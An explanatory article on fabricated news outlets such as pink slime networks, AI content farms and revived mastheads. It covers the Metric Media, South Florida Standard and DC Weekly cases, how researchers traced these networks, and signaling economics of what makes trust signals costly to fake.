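# Telling real news outlets from fabricated ones: provenance and reputation signals after generative AI

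## What is a fabricated outlet, and what makes a sign of trust hard to fake?

A fabricated outlet is a publication whose operators have invented its newsroom, its staff or its independence. Its individual stories may be true or false. People ran such publications long before generative AI (software that writes text and makes images on request), but the software has cut the cost of a presentable one to roughly the price of a web address. Readers, search engines and advertisers judge outlets by reputation signals, which are anything people or software use as evidence that an outlet is trustworthy, such as a familiar name, a staff page, a press card or a good rating.

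On June 25, 2026, a site called The Editorial published a feature claiming that a media startup had bought 47 weekly newspapers in Alabama, replaced their journalists with AI and ruined them all. Many people shared the story, which was false according to BirminghamWatch's *Another phony story. But (surprise!) some people still trust the media* (2026). A board member of Tiny News Collective, which supports new local newsrooms, believed it and recommended it in a blog post, *A right-wing media chain tried to replace 47 newspapers with AI*, then added an apology at the top. In a second post, *I have a theory about AI fake news site The Editorial*, the board member recalled the feature as decently written and apparently well cited. The writer did not know who ran the site but guessed that its operators meant to feed propaganda to AI models.

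### The kinds of fabricated outlet

The Editorial appears to be an invented outlet, meaning that its operators made up the newsroom. A cloned outlet copies the name and look of an existing news organisation, often at a nearly identical web address. Its operators use the reputation of that organisation, which has reason to defend it.

A pink slime site, named after a cheap meat filler, poses as independent local news while hiding its political or commercial sponsor. The Metric Media network in the United States is a long-running example. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes more recent sites of unknown origin aimed at key US House races.

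An AI content farm publishes machine-written articles in bulk with little human oversight, usually for advertising money. London News North, for instance, ran a story about a school in Enfield becoming apartments for seniors, but the school was in Enfield, Connecticut, and the story seemed to come from a Connecticut newspaper (Tameez, 2026, *A group of AI-generated local news websites*). NewsGuard, a company that vets news sources, tracks more than 3,700 such domains, up from 277 in June 2023 (Plagiarism Today, 2026, *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm*). That is only a fraction of the total, since *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reported more than 15,000 in French alone.

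The last kind is a real title under a new owner. The Ashland Daily Tidings, founded in Oregon in 1876, closed in 2023 and its web domain went inactive. Soon a website was publishing under the same name. It listed eight contributors, none a reporter working in southern Oregon. Haas (2024), in *AI slop is already invading Oregon's local journalism*, found that several were real journalists elsewhere whose names and photographs the operators had stolen. According to Online Journalism Awards' *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck*, WIRED's Kate Knibbs traced more than 2,000 revived sites, including the Hong Kong newspaper Apple Daily, to a single entrepreneur in Serbia.

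Other new owners pay for the title. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that Brown Brothers Media bought established sites on subjects such as space travel, parenting and business, then filled them with thousands of machine-written articles a month. The company had claimed more than 50 million page views a month. *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the company made up a NASA engineer for a byline at Space Daily, one of the sites it bought. Within thirteen days of the first exposé, the company had stopped publishing, at least temporarily (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026, *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*).

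These kinds overlap. The revived Tidings, for example, was a taken-over title with an invented staff, and it ran like a content farm. For each site, it helps to ask whether the name, the people, the owner or the claimed independence is false.

### Why checking single stories misses the problem

Fact-checkers mostly work on one claim or article at a time, so they can miss problems with the outlet itself. The Wire by Acutus, a US site launched on December 29, 2025, published 94 articles in under four months, with no bylines or named editors. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston ran all of them through an AI-text detector, which classified only three as human-written. Johnston also found a form for briefing an "AI interviewer" in the site's public code. More than a third of the articles read to Johnston like paid advocacy for interest groups, while the others looked more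 like ordinary coverage. For a piece on skills-based hiring, a Harvard Business School professor had supplied real comments, probably to a software agent posing as a reporter. A fact-checker who called the professor would have confirmed the quotation without learning anything about the outlet.

The Tidings would have passed many such checks too. Bert Etling, who runs the local site Ashland.news, recognised his reporters' work there under new headlines, with the sentences altered but the quotations unchanged. The facts were right where the copying was faithful, but the claim that anyone at the Tidings had gathered them was false.

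Accurate stories also make readers more likely to believe the few that matter to the operator. Suppose one article in twenty is planted for a sponsor and the rest are harmless. A careful reader who checks ten articles at random will miss every planted one about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power), and will then trust the site more. A planted article need not contain a false sentence, since a sponsor can achieve much of what it wants by choosing what to cover and whom to quote.

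Checking individual stories still catches careless operators, and one false feature was enough to expose The Editorial. But the work grows with every article, and no checker can keep up with thousands of articles a month, whereas a judgement about the outlet covers all of them at once.

### Identity, provenance and reputation

People who ask whether a news site is "real" tend to combine several questions: who published it (identity), where a file came from and what anyone has done to it since (provenance), and whether the publisher has earned trust (reputation). A good answer about identity or provenance does not settle the question of reputation.

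The Tidings had the same name and address as a paper more than 140 years old, but its publisher was unknown. The website named a Texas company, Difference Media, as its owner, but a company official told Haas that it owned no newspapers. If a provenance record had existed, it would have led back to Ashland.news and other newsrooms. The paper's reputation was genuine, but former staff had built it.

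Space Daily is the harder case because Brown Brothers really did own it. A signed record stating that an article came from Space Daily would have been correct, even though the NASA engineer did not exist. So a perfect technical solution to identity and provenance would stop clones and forged attributions, but it would not stop someone from lawfully buying a trusted name and misusing it.

It can also remain unclear who is behind an outlet, even after extensive investigation. Johnston linked Acutus to a Republican public relations firm and inferred from the firm's client list that a political fund backed by OpenAI's president was paying for the site. Futurism called the links to OpenAI circumstantial, and both the fund and OpenAI have since distanced themselves from the site, according to Plagiarism Today.

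### Costly signals

Anybody can claim to be trustworthy, so the claim alone is weak evidence. *Job Market Signaling* (1973), by the economist Michael Spence, explains when an outward sign can convey information that a bare claim cannot. In Spence's example, an employer cannot see in advance how productive job applicants will be. Some are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Education does not make applicants more productive, but y units of it cost a weaker applicant y and a stronger one y/2, counting time and effort as well as money.

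Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least t units of education and 1 to everyone else. A weaker applicant who acquires t units is left with 2 − t, compared with 1 for acquiring none, so she won't acquire them if t is greater than 1. A stronger applicant is left with 2 − t/2, which is more than 1 as long as t is less than 2. If t is between 1 and 2, only the stronger applicants acquire the education, so the employer can infer productivity from the diploma.

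Education separates the two groups only because it is harder for one of them to get. If it were equally hard for both, no threshold could separate them. Spence showed that everyone might still get the diploma, because employers would pay less to anyone without one, but the diploma would then convey no information. The same is now true of many standard features of a news site, such as an "About us" page, a statement of editorial standards and staff portraits. A site looks suspicious without them, but having them doesn't show that the outlet is real.

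Tailored job applications lost value as a signal on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short jobs, after AI writing tools spread. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) estimates that employers there had valued an application tailored one standard deviation better than average as much as a $26 lower bid, and that this premium then fell sharply. In the paper's simulation of a market where written applications convey nothing, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines the site's launch of its own AI writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between a tailored cover letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, while the correlation between the worker's record on the site and a reply rose by 22%. The study found no change in overall hiring, so the simulation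 may overstate the harm over those months.

Falling back on track records is sensible, but Cui and colleagues point out that it favours established workers over newcomers. In news, a track record can also pass to someone who didn't earn it. Spence distinguished signals, which a person can alter, from indices, which are fixed. A past record is an index, since nobody can go back and change it. But because a masthead, meaning a publication's name and the standing attached to it, can change hands, a newspaper's founding date is a less reliable index than it appears. Whoever acquires the name gets the date with it.

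For news outlets the condition is short. Let c be what a signal costs an honest outlet and b what the outlet gains from being believed. Let C and B be the same quantities for a faker. The signal separates the two when

c < b and C > B.

In Spence's example both groups stand to gain the same amount, but outlets gain different amounts from being believed. A campaign that needs one story believed before an election may gain far more from it than a two-person newsroom can, and a signal that deters an advertising farm may not deter the campaign.

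Fakers also risk exposure. If p is the probability of being caught and L is the resulting loss, the expected loss is pL, and the faker is deterred when C + pL > B. In practice L is often small. When the former owner of the Tidings looked into suing, his lawyers likened it to "pursuing a phantom". Google removed its advertisements from the pages that broke its rules but left them on the home page.

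### One outlet and three hundred

Fabricators seldom stop at one site. Part of their cost is fixed: they write the software once. Call that K. Each further outlet then adds a cost m, which can be very low. The man behind the South Florida Standard, one of 17 such sites, showed a reporter that a new one took a $10 domain name and about 15 minutes, according to WLRN's *The rise and fall of an AI-driven 'local news outlet'* (2026). For an operator with N outlets the cost per outlet is K/N + m, and the full condition for deterrence is

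K/N + m + pL > B.

Invented figures for one year illustrate the consequence. The software costs $30,000, each outlet costs $50, and a fake outlet brings in $2,000. The chance of exposure is 10% and the resulting loss is $500, so the expected loss is also $50. One defence is an audit of the operating company, which costs $60,000 and covers every title the company owns. Another is to require each outlet to have a local person who answers for it, which costs a faker $3,000 per outlet.

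| Faker's cost per outlet (gain: $2,000) | One outlet | 300 outlets |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | $30,100 | $200 |
| One audit for the whole company | $90,100 | $400 |
| A local person for each outlet | $33,100 | $3,200 |

Only a cost that recurs for every outlet holds back a network. The local person costs the operator more than an outlet earns, however many outlets there are. The audit looks like a much stronger defence against a single fake site, because it adds twenty times as much to the cost as the local person does. Spread across 300 sites, though, it adds only $200 to each, and the operator still clears $1,600 per site. The audit just raises the number of sites needed to break even from 16 to 48.

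The honest outlet has nothing to spread a fixed cost over. If a small newsroom gains $40,000 a year from being believed, the $60,000 audit shuts it out but lets the network through. The local person adds almost no cost, because the newsroom already employs one. Spence noticed a related problem with education. If it came only in amounts of one unit or three, one would be too little to tell the groups apart, and three would be too much to be worthwhile for the stronger group. Certification fees can easily be too low or too high in the same way.

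Exposure can also recur, depending on how far it spreads. If there were no other defence and each discovery exposed only one site, the loss per site would have to exceed $18,500 to make the 300-site network unprofitable. If finding any one site led investigators to all the others, discovery would be practically certain, and a loss of $1,850 per site would be enough. Linking an operator's sites is therefore very useful, provided the operator has something to lose.

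### Three tests for any signal

The algebra gives two of the questions to ask about a domain record, a rating or a press card: how much does it cost to fake, and how much does it cost to earn honestly? The cost to fake is what someone running hundreds of fabricated outlets pays per outlet, including expected losses. The cost to earn honestly is what a small newsroom must spend in money and staff time. A newsroom in its first year is the case to consider because it has no record to show.

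Spence's model leaves out the effort of checking a signal, since the employer sees an applicant's education without having to look for it. Readers of news have to check, and so do the automated systems that now pick sources for them. If checking takes too long, they won't do it, and a faker can claim the signal without doing the work it is supposed to require. The Tidings' staff page named real journalists who did not work there. To establish that, Haas had to search social media and contact former employers, which is much more than anyone will do before reading a food article.

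## How did pink slime networks imitate local news before generative AI?

The largest pink slime network in the United States grew out of a small legal newspaper, the Madison County Record, which first appeared in Illinois in September 2004. Its publisher was Brian Timpone, a conservative businessman and former journalist. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had created the paper for its campaign against lawyers who sue companies, but did not tell readers. *Pink Slime*, a report from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, follows Timpone's ventures from there to the 2022 midterm elections.

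By 2007 a third Record paper was circulating in Beaumont, Texas. A plaintiffs' lawyer there subpoenaed its editor and reporter to ask whether they were trying to influence jurors. The judge allowed the questioning, then changed his mind. Timpone said ownership did not matter because, although the editorial page was pro-business, the news coverage was "flat reporting". The reporters and court cases do seem to have been real, but the papers concealed their owner. At least some of the eleven Record sites now name the Chamber's legal institute on their "About" pages.

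### From supplier to publisher

Timpone's next company, Journatic, reduced the cost of writing local news. From 2006 it turned public records, such as house sales, property taxes and school test scores, into short local items. Software did part of the work, and low-paid freelancers, some of them in the Philippines, did much of the rest. Journatic's customers were real newspapers. In April 2012 the Tribune Company invested in Journatic and gave it TribLocal, the Chicago Tribune's group of 90 town websites and 22 weekly print editions. About half of TribLocal's 40 staff were to lose their jobs.

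That summer a Journatic worker, Ryan Zickgraf, described the operation on the radio programme *This American Life*, borrowing the phrase "pink slime" from a whistleblower in the meat industry. Stories written in the Philippines had carried invented bylines. The Houston Chronicle then found at least 350 fake bylines in articles that Journatic had posted for it. The Tribune suspended its arrangement with Journatic over a plagiarised story, and other newspaper groups cut ties with the company.

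Timpone admitted that Blockshopper, a property-news site that used the same method, ran articles under false names. He said the names got the articles into Google News and protected the people producing them from harassment. If the first reason is true, an automated preference for bylines was already encouraging publishers to invent them. He also defended covering places from a distance, arguing that local reporters go easy on people they might meet at the grocery store. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism acknowledges that researchers have documented cases of this and have also found evidence that knowing a place helps reporters earn trust there.

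Journatic became Locality Labs in 2013 and later Pipeline Media. Newspapers had published Journatic's copy under their own established names, but Timpone's companies now increasingly published under titles of their own and were paid by political groups. In 2015 and 2016 Liberty Principles, a political action committee (PAC, a body that raises and spends money on elections), paid his firm Newsinator more than $300,000 for newspaper advertising. Dan Proft, the conservative activist and broadcaster who ran the PAC, also set up Local Government Information Services (LGIS) with Timpone. By 2019 LGIS had 33 Illinois sites, eleven of them with print editions. A complaint to the Federal Election Commission alleged that LGIS was reprinting campaign material in papers designed to look like community ones, but the commission dismissed it in July 2019.

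Others also imitated local news. In 2014 the Republican Party's committee for House races built about two dozen sites with names like Augusta Update, which attacked Democratic candidates in the style of local news. Election law required the committee to identify itself, which it did at the very bottom of the page. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran at least 48 Twitter accounts with names such as @MilwaukeeVoice. The accounts mostly posted accurate news, apparently to build a following for later use.

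### Metric Media

In October 2019, the Lansing State Journal reported that about three dozen unfamiliar local news sites had appeared in Michigan. They belonged to Metric Media, which management consultant Bradley Cameron had started that year. Other newspapers raised the number of known sites to about 200. The Tow Center's first investigation, *Hundreds of 'pink slime' local news outlets are distributing algorithmic stories* (2019), appeared in Columbia Journalism Review that December and found at least 450.

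The sites formed 21 networks under five organisations: Metric Media, Locality Labs, LGIS, the Record company and Franklin Archer, whose chief executive was Timpone's brother. Metric Media had 189 sites in ten states. By August 2020 there were more than 1,200 sites, over 960 of them Metric Media's, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *As election looms, a network of mysterious 'pink slime' local news outlets* (2020). Metric Media's sites now covered every state except Illinois, where LGIS was already publishing. Most of this growth took a few months. More than 700 domains were registered between July and December 2019, and all of those sites were running before February 2020.

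Many pink slime sites had names that combined a compass point, a place and a newspaper word, as in NE Ohio Times or SW Oklahoma News. Metric Media invented nearly all of its titles, but it also bought an existing Ohio paper, the Mount Vernon News.

### How the stories were made

For two weeks from November 26, 2019, the Tow Center's researchers collected what Metric Media's 189 sites published. They counted more than 15,000 different stories, many of which ran on several sites, for a total of over 50,000 appearances. Only about 100 of the stories had a human reporter's byline. The later *Pink Slime* report gives the sample as all 450 sites, but the original account says 189. Based on the original account, the average site published about 19 items a day and one story with a human byline every four weeks.

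The rest credited automated services or press releases. The automated stories used data from sources such as the Census Bureau and the Department of Education, and petrol prices from GasBuddy. Software fills in a template with the place, the figure and perhaps a comparison with last year, then publishes a version for each town. One story made this way ran on more than 850 domains with different stock photographs.

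The network could publish stories without anyone reading them first, and sometimes it apparently did. After the 2020 election it ran more than 650 stories about grants to election offices from a nonprofit funded by Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg. Many suggested that the money had helped Democrats. Columbia Journalism Review's *The nonprofits and PACs that spent $14 million on the Metric Media* (2024) gives the example of a South Carolina county where the Democratic share had fallen, but the headline said that support "rises -3%".

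The sites also published political material in bulk. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Advocacy groups and Metric Media collaborate on local 'community news'* (2021), the sites ran around 9,000 stories about teachers who had signed a pledge to keep teaching critical race theory, an approach to studying racism that many conservatives want out of schools. One headline reported that no new teachers in a town had signed that week. In other stories, about hotel lenders' "vulture tactics", different sites attributed the same quotation to different people.

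Few stories had an obvious political purpose, and those could easily get lost among the others. Big Sky Times, a Montana site, published just over 1,000 items in 2020, about 70 of them with a byline. At least seven covered one Green Party primary for the US Senate. A committee supporting one of the candidates had a single donor, the PAC of Citizens for Self-Governance, an advocacy group that was also a client of Cameron's consultancy. None of the stories mentioned either connection, so a fact-checker could have confirmed every sentence and still missed both, as with the planted article in the earlier example.

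Metric Media said its purpose was to "fill the void in local communities", and the United States had indeed lost about a quarter of its newspapers since 2005. But when a Miami-area apartment building collapsed in June 2021, the network's Florida titles, about 40 in all, published only one story about it between them, six days later. None of its roughly fifteen Louisiana sites mentioned Hurricane Ida when it struck that August. The network could fill pages about any place for which data existed, but it had almost no one to send to cover events.

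### How the Tow Center linked the sites

The researchers began with one of the Michigan sites in the Lansing State Journal's story. Many of its articles came from Michigan Business Daily, whose website showed that every state had a matching business daily. They looked up the Rhode Island one on RiskIQ, a security service that recorded the tracking codes in web pages. The Rhode Island site's code included an identifier for New Relic, which monitors website performance, and 138 sites had the same identifier. Among them were Legal Newsline, from the Record network, and Blockshopper, which led the researchers to domains registered in Timpone's name.

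Next they looked up the 138 domains in two databases that record each domain's server address, and searched for other domains at the same addresses. They checked the new domains' tracking codes, which led to more sites, and repeated the cycle. Then they checked the results by hand, removed unrelated sites, and used company records, tax returns and campaign reports to find the people involved.

The strength of the evidence depends on the clue, and an operator could have removed any of them.

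| Shared clue | What it proves | How an operator could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Server address | The sites use the same server or hosting service | Rent separate servers, or put every site on a mass-market host |
| Analytics identifier | The sites send visitor data to one account | Open an account for each site, or do without analytics |
| Design template | The sites use the same design or publishing software | Give each site its own design |
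| Byline | The same writer or story supplier serves several titles | Use different names on each title |
| Privacy policy | The site names a company as its operator | Leave the page blank, or form more companies |

A shared IP address can be weak evidence that sites are connected. The researchers looked up one site on Squarespace and one on Wix, two popular website builders, and found more than five million domains at each address. But the network's 450 sites used only about 25 addresses, and Metric Media's Maryland titles were on the same server as LGIS's Illinois ones. Shared analytics identifiers are better evidence because few publishers would give their visitor data to a competitor. Only five of the twenty-odd Google Analytics identifiers appeared in more than one of the networks, and some of those five appeared only on Metric Media's sites. The others connected Franklin Archer, LGIS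 and Locality Labs, which presented themselves as separate companies.

A shared supplier is a more innocent explanation for much of this. Timpone told the researchers that Locality Labs turned public records into news for large newspaper companies and for start-ups such as LGIS. A supplier with many customers would leave the same templates, servers and bylines on all their sites. That doesn't explain why Proft's PAC had its website on the same server as Franklin Archer's, or why the same few executives appeared repeatedly at different companies. But the technical clues mainly show that the sites shared services, so the researchers needed company records to show who controlled them.

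Some clues to who ran the sites later disappeared. Until December 2019 the privacy and terms pages of the Illinois sites named Locality Labs, but by March 2020 those pages were blank. A group of Catholic Tribune sites dropped a line calling them a product of Franklin Archer, though their Facebook pages still named it as the owner. It is unclear whether anyone was trying to hide the connection. The researchers had already seen the Illinois pages, and the Internet Archive keeps old copies of many others, so an operator who wants to stay hidden has to keep the sites separate from the start.

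In 2021 the researchers used another kind of record to study Community Newsmaker, a Metric Media tool for pitching stories. Outside groups had pages there that the tool's home page did not mention. Each page had its own web address and its own certificate, a file in which an issuing authority confirms that an encryption key belongs to that address. The researchers found fourteen of these pages by searching address records and RiskIQ's store of certificates. One was for CatholicVote, a political advocacy group, and another was for a campaign to amend the US Constitution. The operators later moved the pages into the main site, where neither search would reveal them.

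The network was traceable because its sites shared one set of templates and a few servers to save money, so adding another site cost very little. Keeping the sites separate would have made each one more expensive, though probably not by enough to deter an operator with a paying sponsor. No ordinary reader would do the work of tracing the network, but it only has to be done once. After the Tow Center published its full list of domains in August 2020, anyone could look up a site.

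### Following the money

Columbia Journalism Review traced more than $14 million that four PACs and four nonprofits paid to companies in the network in 2021 and 2022. Earlier work had found $1.6 million. Three groups supported by the businessman Richard Uihlein paid about $7.5 million for research, consulting, websites, text messages and automated phone calls. The Metric Media Foundation, the network's own nonprofit, paid nearly $5 million. Two more nonprofits spent $1.3 million on marketing and public relations. The remainder included $240,000 from a PAC funded by the investor Peter Thiel and $57,075 from one that relied largely on Tim Dunn, an oil billionaire who also had a managerial role at Pipeline Media.

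Much of the $14 million bought other campaign services, so the total doesn't show what the news sites cost to run. The foundation had its own donors, so its share doesn't show who was ultimately paying. In 2022, the foundation paid the network's companies $3.4 million for "publishing and distributing", or less than $3,000 for each of about 1,200 sites. Payments between related companies are a poor guide to real costs, but this amount would not pay for even one part-time reporter per site.

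Funders had to report their payments, so their filings contained information that the sites left out. A website can leave its "About" page blank without penalty, but a PAC has to itemise its spending and a nonprofit has to file a tax return, with legal penalties for false statements. Metric Media could not delete a record that its client had filed. Some of the sites disclosed a little about their funding. LGIS told readers that part of its funding came from advocacy groups that believed in limited government, but did not name them.

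Even so, the filings need some interpretation. Uihlein's nonprofit Restoration of America, the largest payer outside the network itself, reported paying $4.6 million to a company called Salvo Page for "research & consulting". Nothing in that entry suggests a link to a news network, but Timpone signed Salvo Page's formation papers, and the company shared an address with Pipeline Media.

Financial disclosures can also arrive too late. PACs report spending almost as it happens, but nonprofits' tax returns become public one to two years afterwards. The $14 million figure came out in August 2024, nearly two years after the election it concerned. Some spending never appears in campaign reports. CatholicVote announced a $9.7 million campaign against Joe Biden in 2020 but reported less than $1 million to the Federal Election Commission, and the reported spending included no payment to Metric Media.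 The commission's rules cover only a narrow range of digital advertising.

Facebook's public library of political ads filled part of the gap by showing that CatholicVote had spent between $34,200 and $43,176 promoting the network's stories, all in the last twelve days before the vote. Such spending has continued. Carnegie Mellon University's *Stealth Partisan Outlets Exploit Trust in Local Journalism* (2026) reports that partisan operations spent millions of dollars on social media ads for pink slime sites ahead of key elections. However, an ad library identifies only the ad's buyer, who may not own the site. The origin of the 2026 sites that Huo described was still unknown days before the election.

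### The Democratic-aligned networks

Democrats have used the same approach on a smaller scale. Before the 2022 midterms, Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* identified at least 51 sites with names such as Milwaukee Metro Times and Mecklenburg Herald, all in states with close races. The sites mixed stories that favoured Democratic candidates with short sports items and local news from other sources. Their "About" pages named a Florida company, Local Report Inc. The bylines included six writers at the American Independent, a progressive outlet in Washington that the Democratic operative David Brock had founded.

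Local Report barely promoted its stories, and political campaigns may have been a more important audience than ordinary readers. One of its sites insinuated that Georgia's governor could order investigations under the state's abortion ban, and the Democratic candidate Stacey Abrams shared the story the same day. After a reporter at the Columbus Ledger-Enquirer complained that the site had lifted his work, Abrams deleted her post and linked to his article instead. The American Independent said it had a "co-publishing agreement" with Local Report but would not say who had editorial control. Both organisations said they were bringing fact-based news to local communities, and Metric Media made a similar claim.

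Courier is harder to classify. Tara McGowan, a Democratic strategist, launched it inside ACRONYM, a political nonprofit, and it later opened newsrooms in swing states. Its Michigan title, The 'Gander, employs reporters who live in the state and have worked for other local publications. But Courier also tests whether its articles change votes. In 2022 it showed 5,200 voters a Facebook ad for a 'Gander article about abortion, and reported that they became four percentage points more opposed to making abortion a crime again. By mid-November it had spent about $800,000 on abortion-related Facebook ads.

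NewsGuard gave Courier its red rating in 2020 for not being open about its agenda. Courier later hired Jay Rosen, a journalism professor at New York University, who helped write statements of each newsroom's values, and in November 2023 it named several investors on its website. NewsGuard was still counting it as pink slime in 2024. Columbia Journalism Review's *The rise of partisan local newsrooms* distinguishes secretive networks of automated stories from partisan newsrooms with local ties and some solid reporting. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism discusses Courier with the partisan newsrooms, though it calls the case "a gray area". Matthew Pressman, a journalism scholar at Seton Hall University, saw nothing unusual in a news outlet with an ideology, but thought the voter testing belonged in a political campaign.

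People disagree about whether Courier is pink slime because they define the term differently. If it means a site that hides its sponsor, Courier came close in its early years and has since moved away from that. Courier still qualifies under a definition that covers any outlet political donors fund to win elections. The first definition seems more useful here because it concerns a deception, which an outlet can correct by disclosing who funds it.

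### What NewsGuard counted

In June 2024, NewsGuard's *Sad Milestone* (2024) reported 1,265 pink slime sites in the United States, compared with 1,213 daily newspapers. According to Axios' *Dark money news outlets outpacing local daily newspapers* (2024), 45% of the sites were aimed at swing states. NewsGuard concluded that a website claiming to cover local news was now more likely than not to be fake.

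NewsGuard's numbers don support that conclusion, because they compare pink slime sites only with daily newspapers. This leaves out weekly newspapers, local broadcasters and online-only newsrooms, where much honest local reporting now happens, and ignores how many people read each site. The newspaper figure was also a year old. The pink slime total includes Courier and States Newsroom, whose place in the category is open to dispute. It also counts each domain as a separate outlet, so one group's sites make up much of the total. The Tow Center attributed more than 1,100 sites to the extended Metric Media network alone.

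The number of sites was also rising slowly. NewsGuard's *Secretly Partisan-Funded Websites Posing as Independent Local News Sites* (2022) counted 1,202 sites, against 1,230 daily newspapers, and the total rose by 63 over the next nineteen months, to 1,265 in 2024. The 2024 total included 64 newly identified sites, with names like The Miami Chronicle, that NewsGuard linked to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff living in Moscow. Without them, the count would have been 1,201, one lower than in 2022 and still below the number of dailies. The growth came from a Russian operation that used AI, while the older American networks had stopped expanding.

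In November 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *Ohio midterms prove "pink slime" news is bipartisan* reported more than sixty sites that looked like Ohio local news but belonged to partisan networks. One of them, Buckeye Bulletin, was linked to a conservative donor group in California. Another, TiffinOhio, mostly republished other newsrooms' work but also ran its own stories criticising Republicans. Democratic groups spent more than $1 million on Facebook ads for its stories between early August and Election Day. The site's publisher was a real person who had worked on Democratic campaigns, but the Tow Center's researchers could not independently verify the identities of its four staff reporters.

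## What does it take to fabricate an outlet now, and who does it?

Metric Media filled its sites with public data and templates, and Timpone's earlier company also paid freelancers to write. An operator can now have a language model (software that generates text on request) reword another outlet's story, so a new site needs hardly any labour. The people who do this have very different motives, and one of the best-documented cases of 2026 had no obvious connection to politics.

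### The South Florida Standard

In May 2026 The Florida Trib published an investigation, republished by WLRN, showing that a site called the South Florida Standard had used AI to invent its staff, including their portraits and biographies. Its editor-in-chief, Sofia Delgado, was described as a bilingual mother of two from Hialeah. The site published three stories a day, including weekends, and four on Easter Sunday. It used AI to reword stories from real outlets, apparently the site Florida Politics more than any other. Most of the staff had left no trace elsewhere except a few social media profiles from early 2026 with no posts or followers.

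The site's administrators answered a reporter by email but would not identify themselves. They said that AI had generated the staff names at random and that they planned to build up the site's standing with search engines and sell it to a domain investor. They then started deleting staff biographies and eventually took the whole site offline.

The Trib and its partner, the podcast *Question Everything*, found the operator through the site's source code, the instructions that a browser downloads to display a page and that anyone can read. Casey Frechette, a journalism professor at the University of South Florida, found that the Standard shared its code with the Charleston Sentinel in South Carolina and the San Francisco Download in California, and was "99% confident" that one operator ran all three. The code also contained links to The Discoverability Company, a Philadelphia firm that helps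 clients push embarrassing results off the first page of a Google search. As with Metric Media, the operator had reused material on several sites, and could have removed the links to the firm.

The firm's founder, Drew Chapin, pleaded guilty in 2021 to defrauding investors and now advises other people with convictions. In a webinar he told them to "bury" unwanted search results under new material rather than try to delete them. This may be why at least nine of the "reporters" on the three sites had the same names as people accused or convicted of fraud. One, who covered cars, shared a name with someone who had sold buyers Ferraris that did not exist. At times in 2023, every reporter on the San Francisco Download's home page shared a name with someone convicted of fraud, including Chapin. Some of the reporters also had personal websites with markers linking those sites to Chapin's firm.

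This is unlikely to have happened at random. Anyone searching for those names would first have found a harmless result, a local journalist. Chapin would not confirm or deny that any particular person was a client. He accepted responsibility for the Standard and called it a six-month "experiment" in how search engines rank local sites, though archived pages show that at least one of his sites dates to 2023.

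Chapin said he had set up 17 such sites, which together had more than 3,500 pages and 44,000 visitors, or about 13 visitors a page. He would not give a full list, so these figures are hard to check. The earlier figures of $10 and 15 minutes are better established, because he built that site in front of a reporter. He gave an AI assistant a short prompt, and it produced a mission statement, a staff with biographies and email addresses, and a set of articles.

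Chapin said the experiment did not work very well. Search engines could tell The New York Times from a fake outlet, he said, and his sites were not reaching many people. An operator under investigation has reason to play down the effect of his work, but the visitor numbers fit his account. The sites may still have worked for his clients, since a page that cannot compete in searches for Florida news might rank well in searches for an unusual name. Kevin DeLuca, a political scientist at Yale University, said such sites might also be useful because they are ready to publish an article whenever a campaign or company will pay for one.

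The Standard's old web address now redirects visitors to the Trib's investigation, according to Payne (2026) in *How we cracked the code on an AI-driven 'local news outlet'*.

### What AI changed at DC Weekly

Chapin's demonstration shows how fast someone can build a site, but not how AI changes one that is already running. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) offers a rare comparison of one site, DC Weekly, before and after it began using AI. DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet and belonged to the Russian operation now known as Storm-1516 or CopyCop. The researchers saved its posts before the BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023, then analysed the 22,889 articles it had published from April to November, about 94 a day.

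Until September 20, 2023, the site copied its stories word for word, mainly from The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. At most, the operators replaced the original outlet's name with their own. From that day on, searches for phrases from the articles found no match, though the facts, quotations and pictures still came from other outlets, now mostly Fox News and Russian state media. One article published that day carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 model had generated it. Other leftover notes showed that the operators had asked for a cynical tone towards NATO and a slant in favour of Republicans. They also used the model to score stories for importance, presumably to help choose which to use.

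The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level after it switched to AI. Output had slowed in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier months before that as the baseline, which makes the estimate more cautious. They could not rule out other causes, such as the operators adding staff or servers at the same time.

The study also reports that the site covered a wider range of subjects. The researchers used a statistical model that divides each article among 28 topics, and calculated

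H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. H is zero for an article on a single topic and grows as the article spreads more evenly over several. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which the paper calls almost twice as high, though the increase is 55%. There is a more serious difficulty. The researchers calculated H for each article and then averaged, so the result shows that individual articles mixed more topics. A site could publish the same mixed article every day and score highly. The change of sources is better evidence of variety. The model could translate Russian reports and give mainstream American ones the slant the operators wanted, whereas copying had tied them to outlets that already had it.

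A separate test compared June with October 2023, using a language model to score from 0 to 1 how well a label fitted each article. The average score for mentioning guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69, and for crime from 0.61 to 0.83. The increases remained after the researchers accounted for articles about Ukraine and about Israel, which Hamas attacked that October. They acknowledge that the new mix could have been an accident, since taking more stories from Fox News might have been enough to produce it.

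To find out whether readers noticed a difference, the researchers picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 American adults in an online survey. Respondents rated their agreement with an article's main claim and the credibility of the website that published it. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, and the credibility ratings differed by about one point on a scale of 100, but both differences could easily have been chance. With twenty articles on one subject, the survey cannot show that AI text is equally convincing in general, but the researchers found no sign that the operators lost readers' trust by publishing more.

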